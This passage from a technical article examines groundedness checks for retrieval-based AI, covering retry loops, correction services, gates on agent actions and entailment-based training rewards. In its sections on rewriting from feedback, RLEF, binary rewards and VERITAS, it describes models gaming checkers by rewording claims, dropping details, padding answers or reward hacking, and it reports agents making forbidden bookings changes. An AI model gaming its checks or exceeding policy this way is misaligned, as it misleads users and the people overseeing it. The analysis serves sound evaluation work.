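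But a sound detail that isn't in the source is still unsupported under the usual definition, and unsupported additions are failures under Ren's own rubric. By that standard, Lynx caught only about one in seven of Gemma 4's unsupported answers, which is hard to reconcile with high recall. The 3.3% is best read as the share of answers that both models rejected, and the full share that was unsupported is probably much higher.

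The comparison between models is also less certain than the sorted rates suggest. Ren argues that even the sampled estimates show Gemma 3n to be less faithful than Gemma 4 under every prompt. That holds for the first two prompts, but under the third Gemma 4 is the less faithful model, with an estimate of 53.9% compared with 47.2% for Gemma 3n. Ren has other evidence for choosing Gemma 4. On 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya, a judge marked 11 of Gemma 3n's answers as dangerous under the revised prompt, compared with one of Gemma 4's.

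### Block, warn, correct or ask a person

A live check also needs a rule for what happens to answers that fail. Take the classifier from the first worked example, which failed 15 of 20 unsupported answers and 8 of 80 supported ones:

| Action | The 15 unsupported answers | The 8 supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Users never see them | Users lose them |
| Warn | Users see them with a warning | Users see them with an undeserved warning |
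| Correct | Users see a new version, which may be right | Users see a new version, which may be worse |
| Pass to a person | A reviewer can stop them | A reviewer can release them, but late |

None of these actions affects the five unsupported answers that passed.

False fails do the most harm when the filter blocks answers, especially in an emergency. The one answer from Gemma 4 that the judge marked as dangerous recommended back blows, chest thrusts and calling for help for a child choking on a coin. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged answers and classified this advice as standard first aid, although no clinician has confirmed its assessments. A filter that acted on the judge's verdict would have withheld the advice from a nurse who needed it within seconds.

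A strict grounding filter would also conflict with MAM-AI's instructions, which require the model to say when the retrieved passages aren't relevant and then answer from general medical knowledge. The passages don't support such an answer, so Amazon's Classic tier, for example, should give it a low grounding score. Before adding such a filter, a developer has to decide whether the model may use knowledge from outside the retrieved passages.

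A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken block, because the user still gets the answer and can check it against the source. This works best if the warning points to a particular sentence. Warnings lose their value when most of them are mistaken, which will happen if unsupported answers are rare. Sometimes a warning is the only option left. AWS cautions that when Bedrock sends an answer piece by piece, the filter may mark it as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

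If a checker wrongly fails a supported answer and a model rewrites it, the rewrite may introduce an error by dropping a qualifier or changing a correct number. The developer can check the rewrite too, but each additional check gives an unsupported answer another chance to pass by mistake.

A human reviewer can overturn a false fail without changing the answer, but review takes time, and reviewers make mistakes too, as TRIVIA+'s trained annotators did. Review suits a hospital preparing patient leaflets better than a midwife whose patient is bleeding. When an answer fails, the app could show the midwife the guideline passages so she still has something to act on. Ren leaves it to clinicians to decide when the app should hold back an answer and what it should tell the nurse instead, because that depends on which decisions nurses may make themselves and which they must refer to a doctor.

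## Agent loops that rewrite an answer until it passes

When an answer fails a groundedness check, the system can also try again. In a typical loop, the software retrieves passages, a language model drafts an answer, and a check scores the draft against the passages. If the draft passes, the system releases it. If it fails, the system rewrites the draft, searches for other passages, or stops and tells the user that it found no reliable answer. The loop can recover from a false fail by trying again, but not from a false pass, because the system has already released the draft.

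### From Self-RAG to hallucination graders

*Self-RAG* (2023), an early version, puts the check inside the language model by training it to write labels, called reflection tokens, along with its answer. Three of these labels cover whether to retrieve passages, whether a passage is relevant, and whether it fully supports, partially supports or doesn't support what the model has just written. A fourth rates how useful the whole response is (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

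*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a system that checks retrieved documents before drafting an answer. A classifier scores each document for relevance to the question. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system extracts the useful parts. If they all score below a lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the extracted parts with web results. According to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), the classifier is a fine-tuned T5-large whose scores run from −1 to 1, and the original thresholds for one set of questions were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discards its documents only if they all score close to the minimum. The classifier doesn't evaluate the answer, so it can't detect an unsupported claim that the model adds after retrieving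 a good document.

Both methods need a specially trained model. Developers who build agents often use a "hallucination grader" instead, an LLM judge that answers yes or no when asked whether the documents support the draft. A classifier such as HHEM or MiniCheck can fill the same place at lower cost. A simple version of the loop looks like this:

```
passages = search(question)
feedback = none

repeat up to 3 times:
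    draft = write(question, passages, feedback)
    if support_score(passages, draft) >= threshold:
        return draft
    if the passages lack the answer:
        passages = search(reworded question)
        feedback = none
    else:
        feedback = the sentences that failed

return "I couldn't find a reliable answer in these documents."
```

The three-attempt limit keeps the loop from running forever when the documents don't contain the answer, and the last line lets the system abstain. The feedback step needs a checker that scores each sentence separately, which HHEM doesn't do.

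### Why retries let more errors through

Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and 5% of the model's drafts for them are unsupported. The other 20% are hard, and 80% of the drafts for them are unsupported. Without a check, 20% of all answers are unsupported. Suppose also that the check catches 70% of unsupported drafts and passes 90% of supported ones.

With one attempt at each of 1,000 questions, 720 supported drafts and 60 unsupported ones pass, so 7.7% of the released answers are unsupported. The system withholds the other 220. If it instead writes a new draft whenever one fails, and each draft and verdict is independent of the earlier ones, the results are as follows (counts are rounded):

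| Attempt | Questions left | Share of them that are hard | Answers released | Unsupported | Share unsupported | Share unsupported so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 780 | 60 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 220 | 53% | 139 | 29 | 21% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 81 | 83% | 40 | 16 | 41% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 41 | 96% | 18 | 9 | 52% | 11.8% |
| 5 and later | 23 | 99% | 23 | 13 | 57% | 12.8% |

The check is equally accurate on every attempt, but later attempts are mostly at hard questions because most easy ones pass on the first. A draft for a hard question has an 18% chance of being supported and passing (0.2 × 0.9) and a 24% chance of being unsupported and passing (0.8 × 0.3). More than half of the hard answers that pass are therefore unsupported, whichever attempt they come from. If the loop allows only one attempt, it withholds answers to 58% of the hard questions, but with unlimited retries it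 eventually releases an answer to all of them.

Retrying still gives users more supported answers. With no limit, they get 872, compared with 720 from a single attempt and 800 with no check. The right limit depends on how much harm an unsupported answer does relative to the good a supported one does. The second attempt adds 110 supported answers and 29 unsupported ones, so it is worthwhile if the harm is less than 3.7 times the good. For the third attempt the threshold is 1.4, and for the fourth it is 0.9.

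Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. If *a* is the chance that a draft is supported and passes, and *s* is the chance that a draft passes at all, the chance of ending up with a supported answer within *N* attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, the share of passing drafts that are supported. For the hard questions, that share is 0.18 / 0.42, or 43%, and more retries cannot raise the result above it.

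A stricter threshold can raise this ceiling, and retries make it more practical because the loop can try again when the check rejects a good draft. If a higher threshold gives the check 90% recall and 70% specificity, a loop with up to three attempts answers 876 of the 1,000 questions, and 5.0% of those answers are unsupported. The loop answers more questions than one attempt at the old threshold, with a smaller share of unsupported answers, and uses about 1.6 drafts per question.

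Iyengar found a similar relationship with agents that fix software bugs, where the check was a language model's score for each fix. With one attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second try. Iyengar's planning method selected no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. However, the method counts a withheld fix as a failure, so it treats blocking a bad fix as no better than releasing it. A developer who would rather withhold an answer than release a wrong one may want a strict threshold even for a single attempt.

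### The same pattern with unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). A model wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A larger set of tests then showed whether that program was correct. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. Most tasks were either easy or hard, and after a few attempts mainly hard ones were left.

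Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct programs 87% of the time on easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard tasks, which made up the other 42%. The tests rejected 75% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones. By the arithmetic above, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt would be wrong, rising to 28% with unlimited attempts.

When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. In a mathematical version where the harm was ten times the benefit, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model, so it was better not to use the model at all. For some model families, such as Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose slowly and more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why.

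They also found that a weak model with unlimited retries often can't match a strong model's first attempt, because the weak model's accepted programs are wrong too often. The models are old, but the limit doesn't depend on their age. In a RAG system, better retrieval or a better model may therefore help more than another retry.

### When the check repeats its mistakes

The table is based on the assumption that the check's errors are independent across drafts. In practice, the check may make the same mistake on every draft for a question, for example by failing any answer that calls amoxicillin an antibiotic when the source doesn't.

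Suppose, as an extreme case, that the check passes every supported draft on 90% of questions and fails every one on the other 10%. Suppose also that it catches every unsupported draft on 70% of questions and none on the other 30%, independently of how it treats supported drafts. With unlimited retries, the loop then answers 93% of the questions, and 9.0% of those answers are unsupported. This is lower than 12.8% because if the check catches one unsupported draft for a question, it also catches every later one.

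But on 3% of the questions, the check fails every supported draft and passes every unsupported one. The loop then rejects supported drafts until the model happens to write an unsupported one. In many of these cases, a limit of three attempts stops the loop before that happens, particularly on easy questions, where unsupported drafts are rare. The limit lowers the unsupported share to 7.5% and the share of questions answered to 84%.

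Adding a second judge may not help. Iyengar compared eight LLM judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges made almost no difference on those problems. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points. These judges assessed whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them, but developers can run the same comparison on their own labelled answers.

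### Rewriting from feedback

Telling the model which sentences failed should work better than asking for a new draft. In the worked example, 140 of the 220 drafts that fail the first check are unsupported and 80 are supported. Suppose the model uses the feedback to repair half of the 140 and leaves the 80 intact, and the check still catches 70% of the remaining errors. Then 8.7% of the answers released after two attempts are unsupported, compared with 9.7% for fresh drafts.

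The remaining errors may be harder to catch, though. Feedback helps the model remove unsupported claims that the check can detect, but it can also lead the model to reword such a claim until the check no longer flags it. If the check catches only 30% of the errors left after rewriting, the unsupported share is 11.3%, which is worse than starting over.

Vectara sells a model for the rewriting step, launched in May 2025 according to SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025). The model outputs an explanation of each problem and a new version of the answer with as few changes as possible, according to Vectara's *Hallucination correction*. Vectara's *Corrects hallucinations in generated text based on source documents* says the model returns the answer unchanged if it finds no problem and returns an empty text if it finds nothing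 supported. An application therefore needs something to show the user when the text is empty.

The sample request in Vectara's *Correct Hallucinations API Definition* shows why a corrected answer needs another check. The source says only that the Treaty of Versailles was signed on June 28, 1919, and that the United States, represented by Woodrow Wilson, played a major role. The draft dates the treaty to 1920 and names France, Britain, Italy and Japan as the main negotiators. The corrected version changes the year to 1919 and Japan to the United States. It still says that the treaty ended the First World War and that France, Britain and Italy negotiated it, none of which is in the source. If the example is real output, a strict groundedness check should fail the corrected version.

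A correction can pass but no longer answer the question. Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which describes an early version of its correction model, gives an example in which the source contains only the budget and box-office takings of the film *Poseidon*. The draft describes the plot, and the correction replaces it with the takings and the budget, almost in the source's own words. The early version didn't receive the user's question, so it couldn't check whether the user had asked about the plot. The current service accepts the question as an optional input.

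Vectara tested the early version on summaries by 15 language models and found that more of the summaries passed HHEM-2.1 after correction. But HHEM's verdict alone can't distinguish real repairs from errors that HHEM missed. Vectara's later test kit, *HCMBench*, allows more careful testing because it can combine HHEM, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and an LLM judge, and it measures how closely the corrected text resembles the original. Developers can also use it to run a classifier first and correct only the answers that fail, which saves computing.

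### CareGuardAI: a loop with two risk scores

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for answering patients' medical questions. A small model first classifies the question and may ask the patient for details, such as whether she is pregnant. GPT-4o-mini then drafts an answer under instructions that depend on the risk, for example not to prescribe medicine. Two LLM judges, both based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for hallucination. The system releases the draft only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini rewrites it using the judges' feedback, up to three times. If the draft still fails, the system blocks it and refers the patient to a professional.

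CareGuardAI doesn't give its hallucination judge a source document. The judge checks for faulty reasoning and claims that contradict medical knowledge, so a low score means the answer seems true, not that a particular guideline supports it.

In the main result, 99.5% of the answers on MedHallu, a set of 200 medical questions, were "deployable", compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But an answer counts as deployable if both judges give it a 2 or lower, so every false pass counts as a success. In a separate test, the hallucination judge told true answers from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of only 77%, and Nasarian and colleagues note that it is weaker on plausible errors. The 99.5% is therefore a pass rate, and the share of answers free of hallucinations could be much lower.

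The results also don't show how much the rewriting helped. Only 0.5% of the MedHallu answers reportedly needed it. That is hard to reconcile with the 42% of answers that had a hallucination score of 3 or more when the researchers removed the hallucination judge from the gate. With that judge in place, roughly the same share of first drafts should have failed and gone back for rewriting.

Some rewrites are safer because they contain less information. In one test, Nasarian and colleagues supplied an unsafe first answer, listing doses of two medicines, to a parent's question about what to give a child with a fever. The rewritten answer advises the parent to consult a professional and adds only that the right medicine depends on the child's age and weight. The researchers acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

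The published algorithm scores the first draft and the first two rewrites but not the third, a flaw that is easy to copy. Its last step returns the third rewrite and sends the case to a fallback, although according to the accompanying text, the system blocks the answer. A loop should either score its last rewrite or discard it.

### Gates on an agent's actions

An agent that can change a database needs a check before it acts. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested such checks on tau2-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can cancel bookings or change orders. The agents used GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini also served as the check, an LLM judge that compared each proposed change with the company's policy and the conversation so far.

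Im ran 540 conversations under each of four conditions:

| Condition | What happens when a proposed change fails the check |
|---|---|
| No gate | There is no check |
| Verification | The system records the failure and makes the change anyway |
| Correction | The agent revises the change up to twice, and the last version goes through even if it fails |
| Safe termination | The agent revises it up to twice, and the system blocks it if it still fails |

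Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop). A change was forbidden if the task called for none, such as cancelling a booking that the policy didn't allow the customer to cancel. The full set of gates didn't significantly reduce the rate of forbidden changes. With the smaller agent on airline tasks, 11 paired runs had a forbidden change only without gates and four only with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With the larger agent on shop tasks, 17 runs had the right outcome only without gates and four only with them, but that difference wasn't significant either after Im corrected for the number of tests.

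Im traced two of the shop failures to messages being cut off before the judge saw them. The software gave the judge only the first 800 characters of each recent message, to keep its input short. In one conversation, the agent proposed a legitimate change to an order, and the judge rejected it five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950, so no revision by the agent could have fixed the problem. Im didn't measure how many of the other failures had the same cause.

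LLM judges also did poorly when they reviewed the conversations afterwards. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. A simple rule also caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one happened. The rule had an advantage, though, because the definition of a forbidden change already included a mismatch between the two. It also needs someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

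### What a supported answer leaves unchecked

The checks in these loops answer different questions:

| System | Checker | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | The writing model's own labels | Relevance of passages, support and usefulness |
| Corrective RAG | Classifier | Relevance of documents to the question |
| Vectara's HHEM, before its corrector | Classifier | Support for the answer |
| CareGuardAI | Two LLM judges | Clinical danger and apparent truth |
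| The tau2-bench gates | LLM judge | Whether a database change is allowed |

An answer can pass a groundedness check and still be wrong, for example because its source is unreliable or out of date. Agents often choose their own sources, and a loop that searches again after every failure may continue until it finds a page that agrees with the draft. If a hospital's guideline doesn't support a claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, a web search may turn up a forum post that does, and the draft then passes. A source can also go out of date during a task. An agent may read that a flight has seats, spend ten minutes on other steps, and then offer the customer a seat that someone else has bought. The offer can still pass because it matches the agent's record. Developers can restrict which sites a retry may search and have the agent fetch changeable facts again just before it answers.

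The check can also pass a wrong answer when the agent hasn't retrieved all the relevant evidence. Suppose the first page of a shop's policy allows returns within 30 days and the second excludes sale items. If the agent has read only the first page, it can tell a customer with a sale item that she has 30 days to return it, and the check passes the answer because the first page supports it. If the loop stops at the first pass, the agent won't go on to read the second page.

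A groundedness classifier also passes an accurate report of a wrong action. If an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy and tells the customer it has, the agent's record of the cancellation fully supports the message. To prevent this error, the system has to check the action against the policy before the agent takes it. Vectara now sells a separate product that reviews an agent's proposed tool calls before they run, according to TechIntelPro's *Vectara Launches Tool Validator for Secure Enterprise AI Agents* (2025).

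Errors can also spread through an agent's memory. An agent working on a long task may save its conclusions as notes and use them as sources later. If an unsupported claim passes the check and enters the notes, a later answer that repeats it is supported by those notes. Suppose an agent saves ten conclusions and each has a 7.7% chance of being unsupported, the rate after one attempt in the worked example. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one note is wrong is 1 − 0.923^10, or 55%. At 12.8%, the rate with unlimited retries, the chance is 75%. To keep these errors from being used as evidence, the agent can save the original passages with each note, and the check can compare later answers with those passages instead of the notes.

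## Entailment as a training reward: from RLEF to search agents

A loop that rewrites failed answers doesn't change the language model, which will make the same mistakes on the next question. Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model, and nobody has to write correct answers for it to imitate. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a checker scores each one. An update then makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

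Suppose a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and six of eight answers to a prompt pass. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO weights each answer by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average, so each pass gets 0.25 / 0.433 = 0.58 and each fail gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. An unsupported answer that passes by mistake also gets 0.58. If all eight answers pass, or all fail, every weight is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

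### RLEF: a reward for entailed summaries

Before GRPO existed, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an NLI model's score as the reward for training a summariser, in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their method, RLEF, trains a T5 model with 11 billion parameters on XSum, a set of BBC news articles in which each article's opening sentence is treated as a summary of the rest. Earlier research found that only about 20% of these sentences follow from the remaining text, because the opening often contains facts that the article doesn't repeat. A model trained to imitate these sentences therefore also learns to add facts that aren't in the text it is summarising.

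RLEF starts from such a model and scores its summaries with the NLI model from the *TRUE* study. The reward for a finished summary is

reward = (1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) + α × log(P_start / P_now)

Here P_start is the probability that the starting model would write this summary, and P_now is the same probability for the model in training. The second part is negative if the summary has become more likely since the start of training, so it penalizes drifting from the starting model. Without it, the model could learn to produce any text that the NLI model passes, even if that text is useless as a summary.

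The weight α determines how much drift from the starting model a better entailment score can offset. Suppose one summary has an entailment probability of 0.95, but the model is now 20 times more likely to produce it than at the start of training. Another has an entailment probability of only 0.5 and is as likely as before. With α at 0.1, their rewards are −0.35 and −0.62, so training favours the first, better-supported summary. Raising α to 0.2 changes the rewards to −0.64 and −0.55, and training then favours the second.

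Roit and colleagues tried both weights, and sampled words more randomly when training the model with the lower weight. For comparison, they used the NLI model to remove unsupported summaries from the training data and then trained a model in the ordinary way. The NLI model scored summaries of the whole test set, and three people rated each summary of 100 sampled articles.

| Training | Passes the NLI model | Raters: fully supported | Raters: has the main idea | Raters: concise | Average length in tokens |
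|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (starting model) | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The share of summaries that raters found fully supported doubled, so the gain is real. The score on an automatic question-answering metric not used in training also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. Filtering the data with the same NLI model raised the share that raters found fully supported by only four points, so using the model as a reward worked much better.

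### Why 94.7% passed but raters accepted 56.6%

Part of the gap comes from how Roit and colleagues measured the two figures. The raters saw only 100 articles and were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the source. Even so, all three agreed on only 60% of the summaries. The NLI model, by contrast, was scoring a summarizer trained to get high scores from it, which would normally inflate the pass rate.

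But the gap was almost as large before training (37 percentage points) as after it (38). The NLI model was already much more lenient than the raters, and training raised the NLI and rater figures by about 30 points each.

Training mostly removed the errors that the NLI model could detect, so those that remained were harder for it to catch. Before training, raters rejected 72.7% of summaries and the NLI model rejected 36.1%, so the model caught at most 50% of the summaries that raters rejected. After training, raters rejected 43.4% and the same model rejected 5.3%, so it caught at most 12%.

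A pass nevertheless became more reliable, because there were fewer errors overall. At most 43% of the passing summaries were fully supported before training, and between 54% and 60% were afterwards. (These limits assume that the 100 articles are typical of the test set.)

Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but the article didn't mention. The NLI model passed most of these summaries, perhaps because the same facts appeared in its training data. Rewarding a model for passing the classifier can't teach it to leave out additions that the classifier accepts.

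### Shorter summaries with more of the article's words

RLEF also shortened summaries by about 18% and made them more extractive, meaning closer to the article's wording. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. The copied stretches were still very short, so the model wasn't reproducing whole phrases.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict flipped during training, mostly from fail to pass. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a summary about two people being arrested. In 13, it had chosen a vaguer description, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Others changed the main claim or replaced one detail with another.

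Dropping a doubtful detail is often the right choice in a one-sentence summary, and raters found the main idea in more of the summaries after training. But the same incentive can make a model leave out too much. When Roit and colleagues trained a T5 model with 220 million parameters, it raised its reward by writing summaries half as long as the BBC's. The larger models didn't do this under the same settings. They suggest that a large starting model more reliably assigns low probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty for drifting from that model more effective.

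### Rewarding the share of correct claims

For a long answer, a developer can reward the share of claims that pass instead of scoring the whole text. Researchers have mostly tried this on answers that a model writes without seeing a source. The checker then finds web pages and compares the claims with them. The reward therefore measures factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a given document, but a model can exploit it in similar ways.

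The obvious weakness is that one safe fact has the same accuracy as 50 correct ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested a reward with two extra terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that the evidence supports. The second term rewards detail, but each further fact adds less than the one before. *W* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the two extra terms.

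They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original one.

| Reward | λ | μ | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
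| Accuracy and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone didn't make the answers less detailed, as one might have expected. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while 30 out of 30 score 0.97. The problem was that the model could add irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

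The detail term made this worse. It produced the highest accuracy in the table and over 60% more supported claims than the starting model, but also the lowest win rate as judged by GPT-4o. With λ at 0.01, the term adds only 0.007 to the reward when the number of supported claims goes from 30 to 60.

The study's main model is therefore trained with a reward for accuracy and preference, but not for detail. It still makes more supported claims than the starting model (29.0 compared with 23.5). Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. The final accuracy scores also come from a version of the tool that supplied the reward, although it uses different language models.

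### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen3 models with a binary reward of 1 if the retrieved evidence contradicts nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise, so a partly correct answer gets no credit. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a search function picked the eight passages most relevant to each answer, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole answer against them in one call, which is two to four times as fast as checking claims separately.

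The check detects only contradictions, so an answer with an invented detail that none of the passages mention still earns the full reward. A groundedness classifier should fail such an answer. The looser test has the advantage of not penalising a correct claim when the search misses the page that would support it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared this reward with a graded one, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the error rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, so the test is stricter than the reward. For short answers, it is the share of questions answered wrongly.

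| Reward | Errors in long answers | Errors in short answers | Average on ten tests of other skills | AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Graded | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors more and left the model's other skills intact. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, mainly because the model made fewer wrong claims. The number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

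On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know", which earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. It declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about lesser-known people and things. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so training hadn't erased the answers.

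A binary reward may be harder to exploit because padding doesn't help. If an answer has eight correct claims and two wrong ones, a graded reward gives it 0.8. Adding ten obviously true claims raises that to 0.9 without fixing either error. With a binary reward, the padded answer still gets 0, and the model has to correct or remove both errors to get any reward.

However, a model can also earn the binary reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. This happened in one test when the penalty for drift had a weight of 0.001. Tripling the weight prevented it.

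The experiments also don't show that a binary reward is enough by itself. When the researchers turned the graded score into a pass or fail at 0.5, the model still became less helpful. That version gives full reward to an answer in which half the claims are wrong, so it is much more lenient than the main one. A rating from 0 to 10 for the whole answer also did worse, because the model learned to write in a style that the checker scored highly. The successful version judges the whole answer and fails it if any error is detected.

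The comparison may favour the binary reward in another way. The researchers stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of other skills, yet the model with the graded reward lost 23% on AlpacaEval. The rule should have prevented this if they had applied it to that model too.

An all-or-nothing reward also provides little training signal when almost every answer fails. If each draft has a 10% chance of passing, all eight drafts fail for 43% of prompts (0.9^8), and GRPO gets no signal from those prompts. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by giving each sentence graded credit, but only above a pass mark.

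### Search agents that find evidence and ignore it

A search agent decides what to look up, reads the results and then answers. Developers often train these agents only on whether the final answer is correct, because that is easy to check. But an agent can get the right answer from memory and attach a citation afterwards.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It searches guidelines and research abstracts, writes a list of claims with citations, and chooses an answer. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%. Over the same training, the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They describe an agent that recommends the right heart drug but says it reduced events by 38%, when the trial found 14%.

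Their solution uses an NLI model as a pass/fail check inside the reward. The agent earns credit for a correct answer only if every claim cites a source and at least one cited source entails the claim with a probability above a threshold. If any claim fails, the agent gets no credit for the answer and receives a penalty.

| Training | Accuracy | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
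| Imitation of a stronger model | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the NLI gate | 75.1% | 4.7% |

GPT-5.5 judged the citations, so the measured improvement doesn't depend on the NLI model's own scoring. The agent's score for covering the evidence that physicians considered necessary also rose, from 58.7 to 82.6, so it didn't pass the gate by saying less.

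A gate that needs only one of several citations to support a claim becomes less reliable as the agent cites more passages. Suppose the NLI model wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 5% of the time when checking it against one passage. If the agent cites ten passages and the errors are independent, the chance that the claim is accepted rises to about 40%. Chen, Zhang and Cai therefore subtract a small amount from the agent's reward for every search. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also includes citations in the reward. It breaks a question into smaller ones and checks that the agent answers each with a correct citation.

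### VERITAS: reasoning that follows from the search results

The agent's reasoning between searches can also go wrong. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) distinguish three links. Each search should follow from the reasoning before it, the reasoning after a search should follow from the retrieved text, and the final answer should follow from the last piece of reasoning. In the agents they tested, which had been trained to give correct answers, the link from retrieved text to reasoning was often weak. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, Search-R1's reasoning was faithful to the retrieved text only 56% of the time.

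Their method, VERITAS, adds small rewards for two of the links:

reward = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning follows from retrieved text + 0.02 × answer follows from reasoning

Calling a large judge for every piece of reasoning would cost too much, so the researchers trained a cheaper model to do the checking. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples, then trained Qwen2.5-14B to reproduce the labels using 24,000 of them. The smaller model agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could be from about 84% to 95%.

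They then trained Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter model again with different rewards. The table averages seven sets of questions.

| Reward | Correct answers | Reasoning faithful to retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Correct answer and format | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| Correct answer and faithfulness, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Correct answer and faithfulness, phased in | 44.7% | 69.7% |

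The second row shows how an unrelated reward can affect faithfulness. With a bonus for using the right format, the agent often searched again without discussing what it had found. It kept searching until it reached the limit and then had to answer.

The last two rows use only the reward for following the retrieved text. When Zhou and colleagues applied this reward from the start, faithfulness rose most but accuracy hardly changed. They call this reward hacking and recommend training for correct answers first, then phasing in the faithfulness reward. This order gave higher accuracy, and three repeat runs all came within half a point of the published figure.

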